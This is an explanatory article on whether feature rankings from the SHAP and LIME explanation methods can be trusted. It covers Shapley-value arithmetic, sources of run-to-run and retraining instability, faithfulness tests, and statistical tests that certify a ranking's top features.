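# Can feature rankings from SHAP and LIME be trusted? Statistical guarantees, stability and faithfulness

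## What SHAP and LIME report, and what makes an explanation reliable

SHAP and LIME are two methods for explaining the predictions of a machine-learning model, which is a function fitted to past cases. The model takes in facts about a new case, called features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a number, the prediction. Many accurate models combine their features in ways too complex for anyone to follow. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. SHAP and LIME give each feature an attribution score, a number for its share in the prediction, without changing the model. Researchers call these scores a post-hoc explanation because the methods run after training and separately from the model.

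Banks and insurers use such explanations widely. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected answers from 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation. The two most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's features (72%), and Shapley additive explanations, or SHAP (64%).

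Scores can be local or global. A local score helps explain a single prediction, such as the model's output for one loan applicant. A global score describes the model's behaviour over many cases and is usually an average of local scores. The common global version of SHAP averages their absolute values, because otherwise a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half would average near zero. Local and global scores can rank features quite differently. For example, a past bankruptcy may decide the few loan applications that contain one but still rank near the bottom globally.

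### Dividing a prediction among its features

SHAP scores are based on a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating features as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

The rule needs one ingredient, a value function. For any subset S of the features, v(S) is what the model would output if it had only the features in S to go on. With N the set of all features and d their number, the Shapley value of feature i is

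$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So if the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the average change in output when feature i appears, taken over all possible orderings.

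Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt to score applicants from 0 to 1, where higher is better. One applicant's score is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only income, 0.40 with only debt and 0.80 with both. A feature's Shapley value here is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Income raises the score by 0.20 when added first (from 0.30 to 0.50) and by 0.40 when added after debt (from 0.40 to 0.80), so its Shapley value is 0.30. Debt raises the score by 0.10 when added first and by 0.30 when added second, so its value is 0.20.

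The two values add up to 0.50, exactly the difference between 0.30 and 0.80. This property is called efficiency (Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and some other papers call it completeness). Each value differs from what the feature adds alone, which is 0.20 for income and 0.10 for debt. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both features, and the rule splits it equally between them.

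Drawing on older results in game theory, Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination as before. This result holds for a given value function, but it does not show which one to choose.

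### What "unknown" means in practice

Most models cannot accept a row with blanks, so SHAP fills them from background data, which are rows usually taken from the training data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan request. To find the model's output with payment history alone, the software keeps "good", copies savings and loan size from a background row, and runs the model. It repeats this with other background rows and averages the outputs.

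In the two-feature loan, the 0.50 for income alone could be the average of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, which the model returns when four background rows supply four different debts. With nothing known, the whole row comes from the background, so the 0.30 is the average prediction over the background rows. A different background may change every input to the calculation except the 0.80. Last year's successful applicants and the general population are both defensible backgrounds for explaining a refusal, but they compare the applicant with different groups, so the rankings may differ. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and that a ranking is meaningful only together with its assumptions. Filling in features from background rows is itself only one of several possible value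 functions.

The computation SHAP needs grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have four subsets, but twenty have 1,048,576, and the software would have to average each one over the background. General-purpose SHAP software therefore uses a random sample of subsets. The exact score is what the method would report with unlimited sampling, for a fixed model, input, value function and background. Estimation noise is the difference between the reported score and the exact score.

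### LIME's local straight line

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. A model may be too complicated to describe everywhere, so LIME describes it near one input. It makes several thousand altered copies of that input, removing random words from a text or greying out random patches of a photograph. It then runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model adds up a fixed amount for each feature present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, with weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.

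LIME limits its linear model to K features, because one with hundreds of terms would be no easier to read than the original model. It selects the features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model on them by least squares. The resulting coefficients are the attribution scores.

The loan example shows how this differs from a Shapley value. Suppose the applicant's row with both features present has weight 1, the two versions with one feature removed have weight 1/2 each, and the version with neither has weight 1/4. The best linear fit starts at 0.21 and adds 0.33 for income and 0.23 for debt. It predicts 0.78 for the applicant, while the model outputs 0.80. No linear fit can pass through all four points, because none can reproduce the extra 0.20 that appears only when both features are present. If K is 1, LIME reports only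 income.

Lundberg and Lee found that changing the weights turns this regression into SHAP. Their version, KernelSHAP, gives the full row and the empty row infinite weight, which forces the fit through 0.80 and 0.30, and uses a fixed formula for the weights in between. Income and debt then get 0.30 and 0.20, their Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's own choice of weights heuristic, which is fair, but Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a small model that a person can understand and that holds near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. This was still a problem in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison of the two methods. LIME's linear fit had a median R² of 0.545, meaning that it reproduced a little over half of the weighted variation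 in the model's outputs around the input. R² was below 0.5 for a fifth of the explanations.

### Why readers use the order

Most people want to know that income ranked first and have little use for its exact score of 0.30. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the example of a scientist whose model predicts disease risk from a patient's genes. The scientist will study the top-ranked genes, and their exact scores hardly matter. LIME also focuses on the top features by limiting each explanation to K of them.

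Small errors in feature scores can change the ranking. If two features have exact scores of 0.21 and 0.20, an error of 0.02 in one of them can reverse their order. If the two features rank fifth and sixth, a top-five list leaves one out without showing how close their scores were.

The harm from a wrong ranking depends on who is reading it. Hwang and colleagues describe Alice, whom a credit model has refused a loan. One run of SHAP ranks the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. A second run, on the same model and application, ranks her savings, current account and credit history highest, so the two lists have no features in common. Following the second list, Alice could spend a year building up savings when she should have asked for a smaller loan.

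A clinician uses the feature ranking to decide whether to believe a prediction. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses flu, and the explanation shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. If the ranking is wrong, the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because it seems to rest on something irrelevant, or accept an incorrect one because it seems to rest on the right symptoms.

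A scientist given the wrong genes loses laboratory time, probably without ever finding out why. A developer looking for a bug risks putting a faulty model into service. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a known case in which patient ID numbers were strongly associated with the diagnosis in the training data, so a model could look accurate by reading the ID. An explanation that lists patient ID exposes the fault at once, but the fault stays hidden if patient ID falls below the cut-off.

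### Four questions inside the word "reliable"

When these readers ask whether a ranking is reliable, they may mean any of four things:

- **Repetition.** Would the same procedure, run again on the same model and the same input, give the same ranking?
- **Retraining.** Would the ranking survive if someone trained the model again?
- **Faithfulness.** Does the ranking describe how the model behaves?
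- **Decision.** Does the person who sees the ranking decide better than without it?

The first two concern rank stability, the degree to which a ranking stays the same when something is repeated, so it is important to specify what is repeated. Alice's ranking changed when the method was run again. More sampling would reduce the estimation noise, and with enough samples every run would return practically the same list.

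More sampling would not make rankings stable across retraining. Training usually has random steps, and two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to move together in lending data. According to the paper, over twenty retrainings SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. SHAP computes the right Shapley values for each model, but the models differ, so more sampling would only make each of the two conflicting rankings more precise.

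How much a reversal on retraining matters depends on who is using the explanation. It matters less to Alice, who needs to know what the particular model that refused her did. The scientist uses the model only to learn about the genes, so a reversal makes the ranking almost useless for that purpose.

The credit example also shows that a ranking can be faithful to its model but unstable under retraining. A ranking can also be stable without being faithful, as with an alphabetical list of the features, which stays the same for every retrained model and describes none of them. This can also happen with the remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, which is to average SHAP scores over 25 or more trained models. The averaged ranking is far more stable, but the lender deploys only one model, and if that model relies more on the debt ratio, an average that shows a tie misdescribes it.

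Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap with the model held fixed. Replacing the background data with a handful of cluster centres, a popular shortcut, makes SHAP's explanations much steadier from run to run. On a large consumer-credit dataset, however, the top three features in 78% to 90% of these explanations differed from the full-background top three by more than the paper's threshold for disagreement. For a decision tree the figure was 89%, against 6% when the background was a random sample of rows. Hwang and colleagues don't call all of this error, because a compressed background defines a different target. But a user who assumed that the steadier explanations were close to the full-background ones would have been misled.

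Efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to a fixed total, doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. If income should rank above debt, scores of 0.20 for income and 0.30 for debt still add up to the correct total of 0.50, but the order is wrong. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, KernelSHAP's scores added up to the required total, within rounding error, in all 3,240 explanations. KernelSHAP enforces that total by construction, however noisy the individual scores are.

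Faithfulness needs its own test, which checks the explanation against the model. A common one is to remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the prediction changes. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which tests stability separately, removing SHAP's top five features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. SHAP's list therefore identified features that those models depended on. The test provides much less evidence about whether the second-ranked feature belonged above the third.

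A ranking that passes that test too may still be useless to Alice, or worse. A score measures a feature's contribution relative to a background. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this from a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed the feature. They consider confusing the two a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings. For example, income can correctly rank first even if no raise Alice could plausibly get would change the model's output.

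Explanations do sometimes help people recognise a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations and three afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. A clinician who sees an unfamiliar laboratory value at the top of the list has no such knowledge to check it against, and could mistake a faithful explanation of a bad model for a good reason to trust the prediction. Only an experiment with people can show whether this happens. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested explanations of AI credit decisions on consumers, and examined their judgement of the cases separately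 from their comprehension and confidence.

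## Why repeated runs give different rankings

Alice's two lists came from the same model and the same application, so the explanation software caused the difference. SHAP and LIME usually estimate their scores from a random sample, and every run draws a new sample.

### Random subsets of features

Shapley Sampling is the simplest estimator of Shapley values. For one feature, the software draws a random order of all the features, treats those that come earlier as known, and records how much the model's output changes when the feature becomes known too. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes. The average approaches the Shapley value as the number of draws grows, but an average over only a few draws can be far from it.

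In the loan example, income adds 0.20 or 0.40 and debt adds 0.10 or 0.30, depending on which comes first. If the software makes one independent draw per feature, four outcomes are equally likely:

| Income's score | Debt's score | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Income |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Debt |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Income |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Income |

One run in four ranks debt above income, although the exact scores are 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. When the order is reversed, the two scores still add up to the correct total, 0.50.

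*The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) tested LIME alongside SHAP's permutation explainer, which makes better use of each random feature order by running through it forwards and then backwards. With two features, one forward and backward pass covers both possible orders and gives the exact scores, but with ten features it covers only two of 3,628,800 orders.

KernelSHAP draws one sample of feature subsets for all the features and fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs for those subsets. By default, the SHAP package evaluates 2,048 subsets plus two for every feature. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, so the default can cover them all and avoid sampling noise. With twenty features, it covers about 0.2% of the subsets. The R package kernelshap by default computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more. The exact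 values are exact only for the background data the user has chosen.

Recent versions of KernelSHAP also keep only ten features by default and set the other scores to zero, so noise can change which features are kept. Hwang and colleagues tried this setting on heart-rhythm data with 278 features. Two runs on the same patient gave different top-ranked features 34% to 38% of the time and different top-three sets about 80% of the time.

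### Why close scores are the hard case

The noise in an average of n independent draws shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. In the loan example, four draws per feature cut the reversals from 25% of runs to 3.5%, and another 11% ended in a tie. Sixteen draws cut the reversals to about 0.1%.

The order settles this quickly because the gap between the two exact scores, 0.10, is as large as the typical error of a single draw. Let σ be that typical error (the standard deviation of one draw) and Δ the gap. To hold reversals to about 2%, the gap has to be twice the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which requires

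$$n \approx \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

draws per feature. With σ at 0.10, a gap of 0.10 needs 8 draws, a gap of 0.01 needs 800 and a gap of 0.001 needs 80,000. If two exact scores are equal, chance decides their order however long the software runs.

Man and Chan repeated the sampling up to 1,000 times per explanation, which should cut the sampling noise by a factor of about 32. The rankings became more stable, but on three of the four datasets they still varied from run to run. Two of those three were synthetic datasets in which 20 of the 40 features were pure noise. The exact scores of those 20 features were probably all close to zero, and so close to each other.

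Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured how much the scores of different features overlap. They ran SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset, across four datasets, and compared the spread of each feature's scores with that of the next feature in the ranking. For normally distributed, equally noisy scores, their criterion for a settled order requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. On the other two, about heart disease and mobile phones, the scores of some neighbouring features overlapped, mostly near the bottom of the ranking.

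### LIME's perturbed points

LIME's randomness comes from the altered copies of the input. For tabular data, the software draws each feature of each copy independently from a normal distribution fitted to the dataset. A second run draws different copies and so fits a different linear model. The feature selection step can magnify the difference, because a feature narrowly excluded in one run may be selected in the next and receive part of what was another feature's coefficient.

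In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed running LIME several times and computing two indices, each from 0 to 100. The first is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The second is based on how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap between runs. They tested both indices on a gradient-boosted credit model built from about 56,000 Italian loan records, running LIME ten times per applicant. For one applicant, one choice of neighbourhood width and regression penalty gave consistent explanations, while another gave a different linear model on every run.

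These indices helped show that a single call to LIME is not enough, but neither measures the order of the features. Income and debt could swap ranks in every other run, and both indices would still be 100 as long as both features stayed selected and their intervals overlapped.

Visani and colleagues also warned that LIME's explanations can be consistent across runs and still approximate the model poorly. A wider neighbourhood makes the coefficients more stable because more points count in the fit, but a single linear model then has to describe a larger region. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) presents a procedure for finding the most stable setting at which the linear model still fits acceptably, as measured by R².

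Studies disagree on whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. Conti and colleagues found SHAP more stable in most cases. Man and Chan found LIME at least as stable for the top features. On one synthetic dataset, LIME ranked the same feature first in all 100 runs, while SHAP's most frequent top feature ranked first in about 80. The answer depends partly on how many samples each method draws, so neither study settles the question in general.

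### Exact scores for tree models

Some models don't require subset sampling because their Shapley values can be calculated exactly. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), exact calculation is generally feasible only when a model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit, as linear models and decision trees do.

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds the output. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested along the way. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives the example of a patient aged 35 with a sugar reading of 60, and a background row with age 60 and sugar 80. One leaf, with an output of 4, requires an age below 55 and a sugar reading of at least 75. The filled-in row reaches this leaf only when age is known and sugar is unknown. If age comes first,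 it adds 4, and sugar then removes the 4. If sugar comes first, neither feature changes anything. Over the two orders, age averages +2 and sugar −2. A short formula gives these shares for a path of any length. Adding them up over all leaves and trees and averaging over the background rows gives the exact scores without random sampling.

Man and Chan therefore put the run-to-run variation of SHAP's tree explainer at zero, as long as the model isn't retrained. But two analysts can still get different exact scores for the same tree model, because the SHAP package offers two value functions. One fills in unknown features from background data. The other, called path-dependent, follows both branches wherever the tree splits on an unknown feature and weights them by how many training rows went each way.

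Sarpong and Commey note that the path-dependent and background versions disagree whenever features are correlated. Suppose a tree splits on income and then, among low earners, on debt. The path-dependent version uses the proportion of low debts among low earners, because only they reached the debt split in training, while the background version uses the proportion among everyone. By default, the package uses the background version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise, so omitting that data changes what the scores measure.

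Large backgrounds also used to take too long to compute. Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the SHAP package would take eight years to explain 3 million network connections against 4.9 million background rows. Their own algorithm took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. They also report that the package uses only the first 100 rows of any larger background, although 100 to 1,000 random rows is a good size according to its documentation. If the background file were sorted from oldest to newest, the scores would be repeatable but measured against only the 100 oldest cases.

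### The background rows

For most other models, users draw a random sample of training rows as the background, and a new sample changes the values that replace unknown features. If 100 rows are meant to represent the whole training set, the exact score is the one computed with every training row, and the draw adds estimation noise around it. If the user wants a comparison with those particular 100 rows, the draw adds no estimation noise, because a different 100 would define a different exact score.

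In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements. They then drew 100 random background datasets at each of several sizes. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 should cut the variance of the SHAP scores by a factor of 10, and their standard deviation by a factor of about 3. For the median feature, the variance fell by a factor of 13.

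The order improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the measurements by their absolute scores, summed over 13,476 patients, and divided each ranking into quarters. They then checked how often neighbouring pairs within a quarter recurred across rankings. Agreement rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, where 1 is a perfect match. Which measurements fell in each quarter varied much less, with agreement of 0.87 for 100 rows and 0.92 for 1,000. The middle of the ranking was the least stable.

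A sum over thousands of patients is still noisy because all patients in a run share the same background. An unrepresentative draw can push many of their scores in the same direction, and summing does not cancel that error. The number of patients is a separate factor. In one experiment in *$\phi$-Table* (2025), global SHAP rankings were already stable with averages over as few as 50 explained cases.

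### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues ran a much broader test of local rankings. They used two small datasets, German Credit (988 loan applicants) and Diabetes (392 patients), and two with about 45,000 cases each, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and two neural networks, one of them an FT-Transformer, designed for tabular data. With the model fixed, they explained every test case five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

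To judge which differences were large, they calculated how much randomly generated explanations would differ. They compared the distance between two sets of scores with the typical distance between explanations that divide a total of 0.4 among the features at random around a common pattern. They compared the disagreement between two rankings with the average disagreement between two lists made by lightly shuffling the same order.

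By the first yardstick the explanations looked stable: the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings were another matter, particularly for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds:

| Dataset | Features | Run pairs above the top-three threshold | Run pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
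| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The contrast is partly due to the thresholds. On Give Me Some Credit, the distance threshold is about 0.12, but explanations with random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those with the full background, so almost any explanation would pass. The top-three threshold is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The top-three percentages are therefore best read as how often at least one of the top three features changed, which happened in about half of the run pairs on Give Me Some Credit.

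Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. On Give Me Some Credit, however, these more confident predictions sometimes had the less stable rankings. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because small scores leave small gaps between features. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset got into serious difficulty, so if the average prediction is about 0.07, the ten features together account for a difference of only 0.05 when the prediction is 0.02.

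Using more background rows made the rankings more stable. Going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the rate of top-three changes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. With the whole training set as background, disagreement on Diabetes almost disappeared, but on German Credit the neural networks' top three still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons. The number of features probably explains the difference. KernelSHAP evaluated all 256 feature subsets for Diabetes, but at most 1,024 of the 65,536 for German Credit.

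Hwang and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two sources of noise, partly because KernelSHAP's seed setting failed to control the draw of subsets. On Give Me Some Credit, their budget covered all 1,024 subsets, so the background rows were probably the main source of noise there. Removing that noise takes a lot of computing time. One run over the 9,000 test cases, with only 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU.

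### A repeatable ranking that misses its target

Making a ranking repeatable is much easier than making it accurate. If an analyst fixed every random seed, Alice would get the same list each time, but it could be either of the two.

Replacing the background data with K-means cluster centres, which SHAP's documentation suggests for larger problems, has a similar effect. The centres hardly change between runs, so the rankings hardly change either. But a centre may not resemble any real case, and a model's output for an average applicant generally differs from the average of its outputs across all applicants.

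Suppose four background applicants have debts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 28,000. With income known, a tree outputs 0.60 for debts below 8,000 and 0.20 for larger ones, so the average output is 0.50. The average debt is 10,000, which the software rounds to the nearest debt in the data, 6,000. The tree then returns 0.60 on every run.

As noted earlier, Hwang and colleagues found that 89% of a decision tree's explanations were above the top-three threshold with K-means and 6% with random rows on Give Me Some Credit, where the full background has 36,000 rows. With CTE, a method that selects 100 rows to mirror the full dataset, the figure was 16%. The tree gives the cleanest comparison because all subsets were within budget, so the reference was the exact score for the full background. For the neural networks, the prediction being explained was not the same in some sampled and reference runs,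 which may have added to the differences.

### Are swaps between close scores harmless?

Most of this instability in SHAP rankings may be trivial. If two features score 0.051 and 0.050, a reader learns much the same thing from either order. Hwang and colleagues attribute the instability to many scores lying close together, which lends this view some support.

The results for the leading feature support the objection on the small datasets. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top-three set changed in more than a quarter of run pairs, but the leading feature changed in only about one in twenty. Most of the changes were lower in the ranking, where swapping the third and fourth features is enough to change the set.

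On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed in 42.9% of run pairs, and for 67.7% of borrowers the five runs did not all agree on it. Choosing the background rows with CTE lowered the 42.9% figure only to 32.0%. Swaps between third and fourth place cannot explain these results, but swaps between two nearly equal top features could. Hwang and colleagues do not report the gap between first and second place for each borrower. Even if the top two features were nearly tied, a lender that gives only the main reason for a refusal would be choosing it by chance, and the ranked list would not show the near-tie.

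In Alice's explanations, one feature's score changed too much between runs for a near-tie to explain its change in rank. Over five runs, her number of existing credit lines had a median score of 0.004, but one run gave it 0.084, and its rank varied between second and eleventh. The model was 94% confident that she was a bad risk. Her case is extreme, since only 0.2% of the randomly shuffled sets of lists disagreed as much as hers did, compared with 68% for the median applicant in the same data.

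Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs together and suggest treating a feature as stable if it reaches the top three in at least four runs out of five. The median applicant has three such features and Alice has none. They offer this rule only as an illustration, and unlike the statistical tests for certifying a ranking, it has no error rate.

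## Testing a ranking after it has been computed

Unlike informal stability rules, a statistical test can limit the error rate, and it needs only one run of the explanation software. The user enters the scores, each score's standard error (the typical size of its estimation noise), and an error rate alpha, often 5%. The test then either certifies a rank or leaves it uncertified. If its assumptions hold, the chance of certifying a wrong rank is at most alpha.

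*Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) presents a test for verifying a computed ranking of any normally distributed measurements. Goldwasser and Hooker applied it to SHAP scores.

### Why comparing first and second place is not enough

The obvious check compares the two highest scores. The user divides the gap by its standard error and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that noise alone would produce a lead at least that large if the two exact scores were equal. A p-value below 5% seems to confirm the order of the two features.

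One flaw is that the user decides what to test after seeing the scores. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, explains the problem with two measurements. Suppose income and debt have equal exact scores. If the user decides beforehand to test whether income leads, noise gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the user instead tests whichever feature leads, a large enough lead by either one gives a false positive, so the error rate is 10%. Doubling the p-value brings it back to 5%. Gutmann and Maymin proved in 1987 that comparing first and second place with this doubled p-value is enough for any number of independent, equally noisy scores.

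Feature scores usually aren't equally noisy. When Goldwasser and Hooker explained one prediction on census data, the features ranked eighth and eleventh had unusually noisy scores for their rank.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with five measurements. Four are very precise. The fifth is very noisy but has the highest true value by a small margin. Noise can easily push it below third place, leaving two precise, well-separated measurements in first and second. Comparing those two gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The first does have a higher true value than the second, but the noisy measurement has a higher true value than either. They calculate that in this setting, comparing only the top two identifies a false winner at least 34.4% of the time, despite a nominal error rate of 5%. Their own test gives a p-value of 0.42 for the same data because it also compares the leader with the noisy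 measurement.

### Conditioning on the observed winner

The reported scores, from highest to lowest, are x₁, x₂, …, x_d, and σ_j is the standard error of x_j. Feature 1 is wrongly ranked first if any other feature j has an exact score at least as high as feature 1's. The test therefore computes a separate p-value for each of the other features.

For one rival, the calculation holds two things fixed. All the other scores stay at their reported values, and so does the average of x₁ and x_j, weighted towards the more precise of the two:

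$$\bar\mu_{1j}=w_j\,x_1+(1-w_j)\,x_j,\qquad\text{where } w_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

Fixing this average removes the unknown overall level of the two exact scores. Only the gap between x₁ and x_j can still vary, so if x₁ goes up, x_j must come down. If the two exact scores are equal, which is the hardest case to tell apart from a real lead, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu_{1j}$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma_{1j}=\sigma_1^2/\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}$.

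Some values in that distribution could never have led to this test, because the user tests feature 1 only if it came first. Its score must therefore be above $\bar\mu_{1j}$, the point where it would tie with rival j, and above the best of the remaining scores. Let $\bar\eta_{1j}$ be the higher of these two limits. Cutting off everything below it leaves a truncated normal distribution, and the p-value is the share of the remaining area that lies above the reported score:

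$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-\bar\mu_{1j}}{\bar\sigma_{1j}}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\eta_{1j}-\bar\mu_{1j}}{\bar\sigma_{1j}}\right)}$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value for the gap. In the comparison with the runner-up, the cut falls in the middle of the curve, so the denominator is 1/2 and the p-value doubles, as it does with two measurements.

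The test certifies first place if the largest of these p-values is at most alpha. With 20 features, this takes 19 comparisons. They don't need the usual correction for multiple tests, which accounts for the extra chance of a false positive from each one, because every comparison has to pass. If feature 1 is not really the best, at least one other feature has an exact score at least as high. The test can wrongly certify feature 1 only if it passes the comparison with that feature, which happens with probability at most alpha, however many other features there are.

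Avoiding the correction makes the test much more sensitive. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) compares it with Tukey's method, a standard way to test all pairs at once, whose threshold rises with the number of scores. For 20 independent, equally noisy scores and an alpha of 5%, Tukey's method requires a lead of about 3.5 standard errors, while the conditional test requires 1.96.

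Sood also proved that, for independent scores, the largest p-value is exactly twice the ordinary one-sided p-value of the smallest standardised gap (the gap divided by its standard error). A user can therefore run the whole test with a calculator and a normal table.

### From first place to the top K

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the test in two ways. Procedure 1 certifies the top K features and their order. It tests the first-ranked feature against all those below it, then does the same for the second, and so on. It stops at the first failure and reports how many ranks passed, so the user doesn't choose K in advance.

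Each step uses the full alpha, again without a correction, because the claims are nested. If the order of the top two is wrong, the order of the top three is wrong as well. The procedure can therefore certify a false claim only if it first certifies the earliest false one, which happens with probability at most alpha. The full proof also accounts for the fact that the data determine which claims are tested. It shows that the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false statement in the certified ranking, is at most alpha.

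Procedure 2 certifies which features are in the top K, but not their order. The user chooses K beforehand, and the procedure tests each of the K leading features against each feature outside the set. It certifies the set only if every comparison passes. The guarantee no longer holds if the user tries several values of K and reports whichever one passes.

Suppose three features have scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. (Software would compute exact scores for so few features, but the arithmetic is the same for more.) The gap between first and second is 0.06, with a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.028. The lead is therefore 2.12 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.017, or 0.034 when doubled. The p-value for first against third is below one in a billion, so the larger of the two is 0.034 and first place passes at the 5% level.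 Second place then leads third by 4.9 standard errors, so Procedure 1 certifies the entire order.

With standard errors of 0.03, the same lead of 0.06 is 1.41 times the standard error of the difference, and the p-value is 0.16. Procedure 1 stops at once and certifies nothing, even though second place is clearly ahead of third. If the user had chosen K = 2 beforehand, Procedure 2 would certify the top two as a set, with a p-value of about 0.001. A reader could then rely on these two features being the most important, without knowing which of them leads. Reducing the standard errors from 0.03 to 0.02 would take 2.25 times as many samples.

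Now suppose that the first two scores have standard errors of 0.02 but the third has a standard error of 0.15. Comparing first with second still gives a p-value of 0.034, so a user who made only that comparison would certify first place. But the third feature has a score of 0.10, and with that much noise its exact score could plausibly be above 0.30. Comparing first with third gives a p-value of 0.19, so the full test does not certify any rank.

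Goldwasser and colleagues found a similar effect in a US health survey that grouped people by education. College graduates reported 3.13 days of bad mental health a month, 1.07 fewer than the next-lowest group, and ranking them lowest was statistically significant (p = 0.002). People who had left school between ninth and eleventh grade reported the most, 5.61 days. Their gap from the next-highest group was almost as large, at 0.95 days, but the p-value was 0.103. The samples in this second comparison were much smaller, with 888 and 451 people, compared with 2,098 and 1,517 in the first.

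A certificate of order guarantees only that the lead is greater than zero. Sood shows how to turn the test into a lower limit for the lead. In the example with standard errors of 0.02, the simpler version gives a limit of 0.06 − 1.96 × 0.028, or about 0.005. First place is certified at the 5% level, but the data are compatible with a lead too small to matter.

### Do SHAP scores meet the assumptions?

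The guarantee assumes that the scores are normally distributed, unbiased and independent, and that the user knows their variances. Shapley Sampling nearly meets these assumptions. Each score is an average of many random draws, so it is approximately normal and correct on average, and the software draws separately for each feature. Goldwasser and Hooker used about 2,000 samples and doubt the normal approximation only when there are perhaps 30.

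KernelSHAP is a harder case because its scores come from a regression on one shared sample. Goldwasser and Hooker cite *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) for a proof that these scores are approximately normal, but the proof covers only a modified version designed to be unbiased. For the original KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee relied on experiments, in which the bias was negligible.

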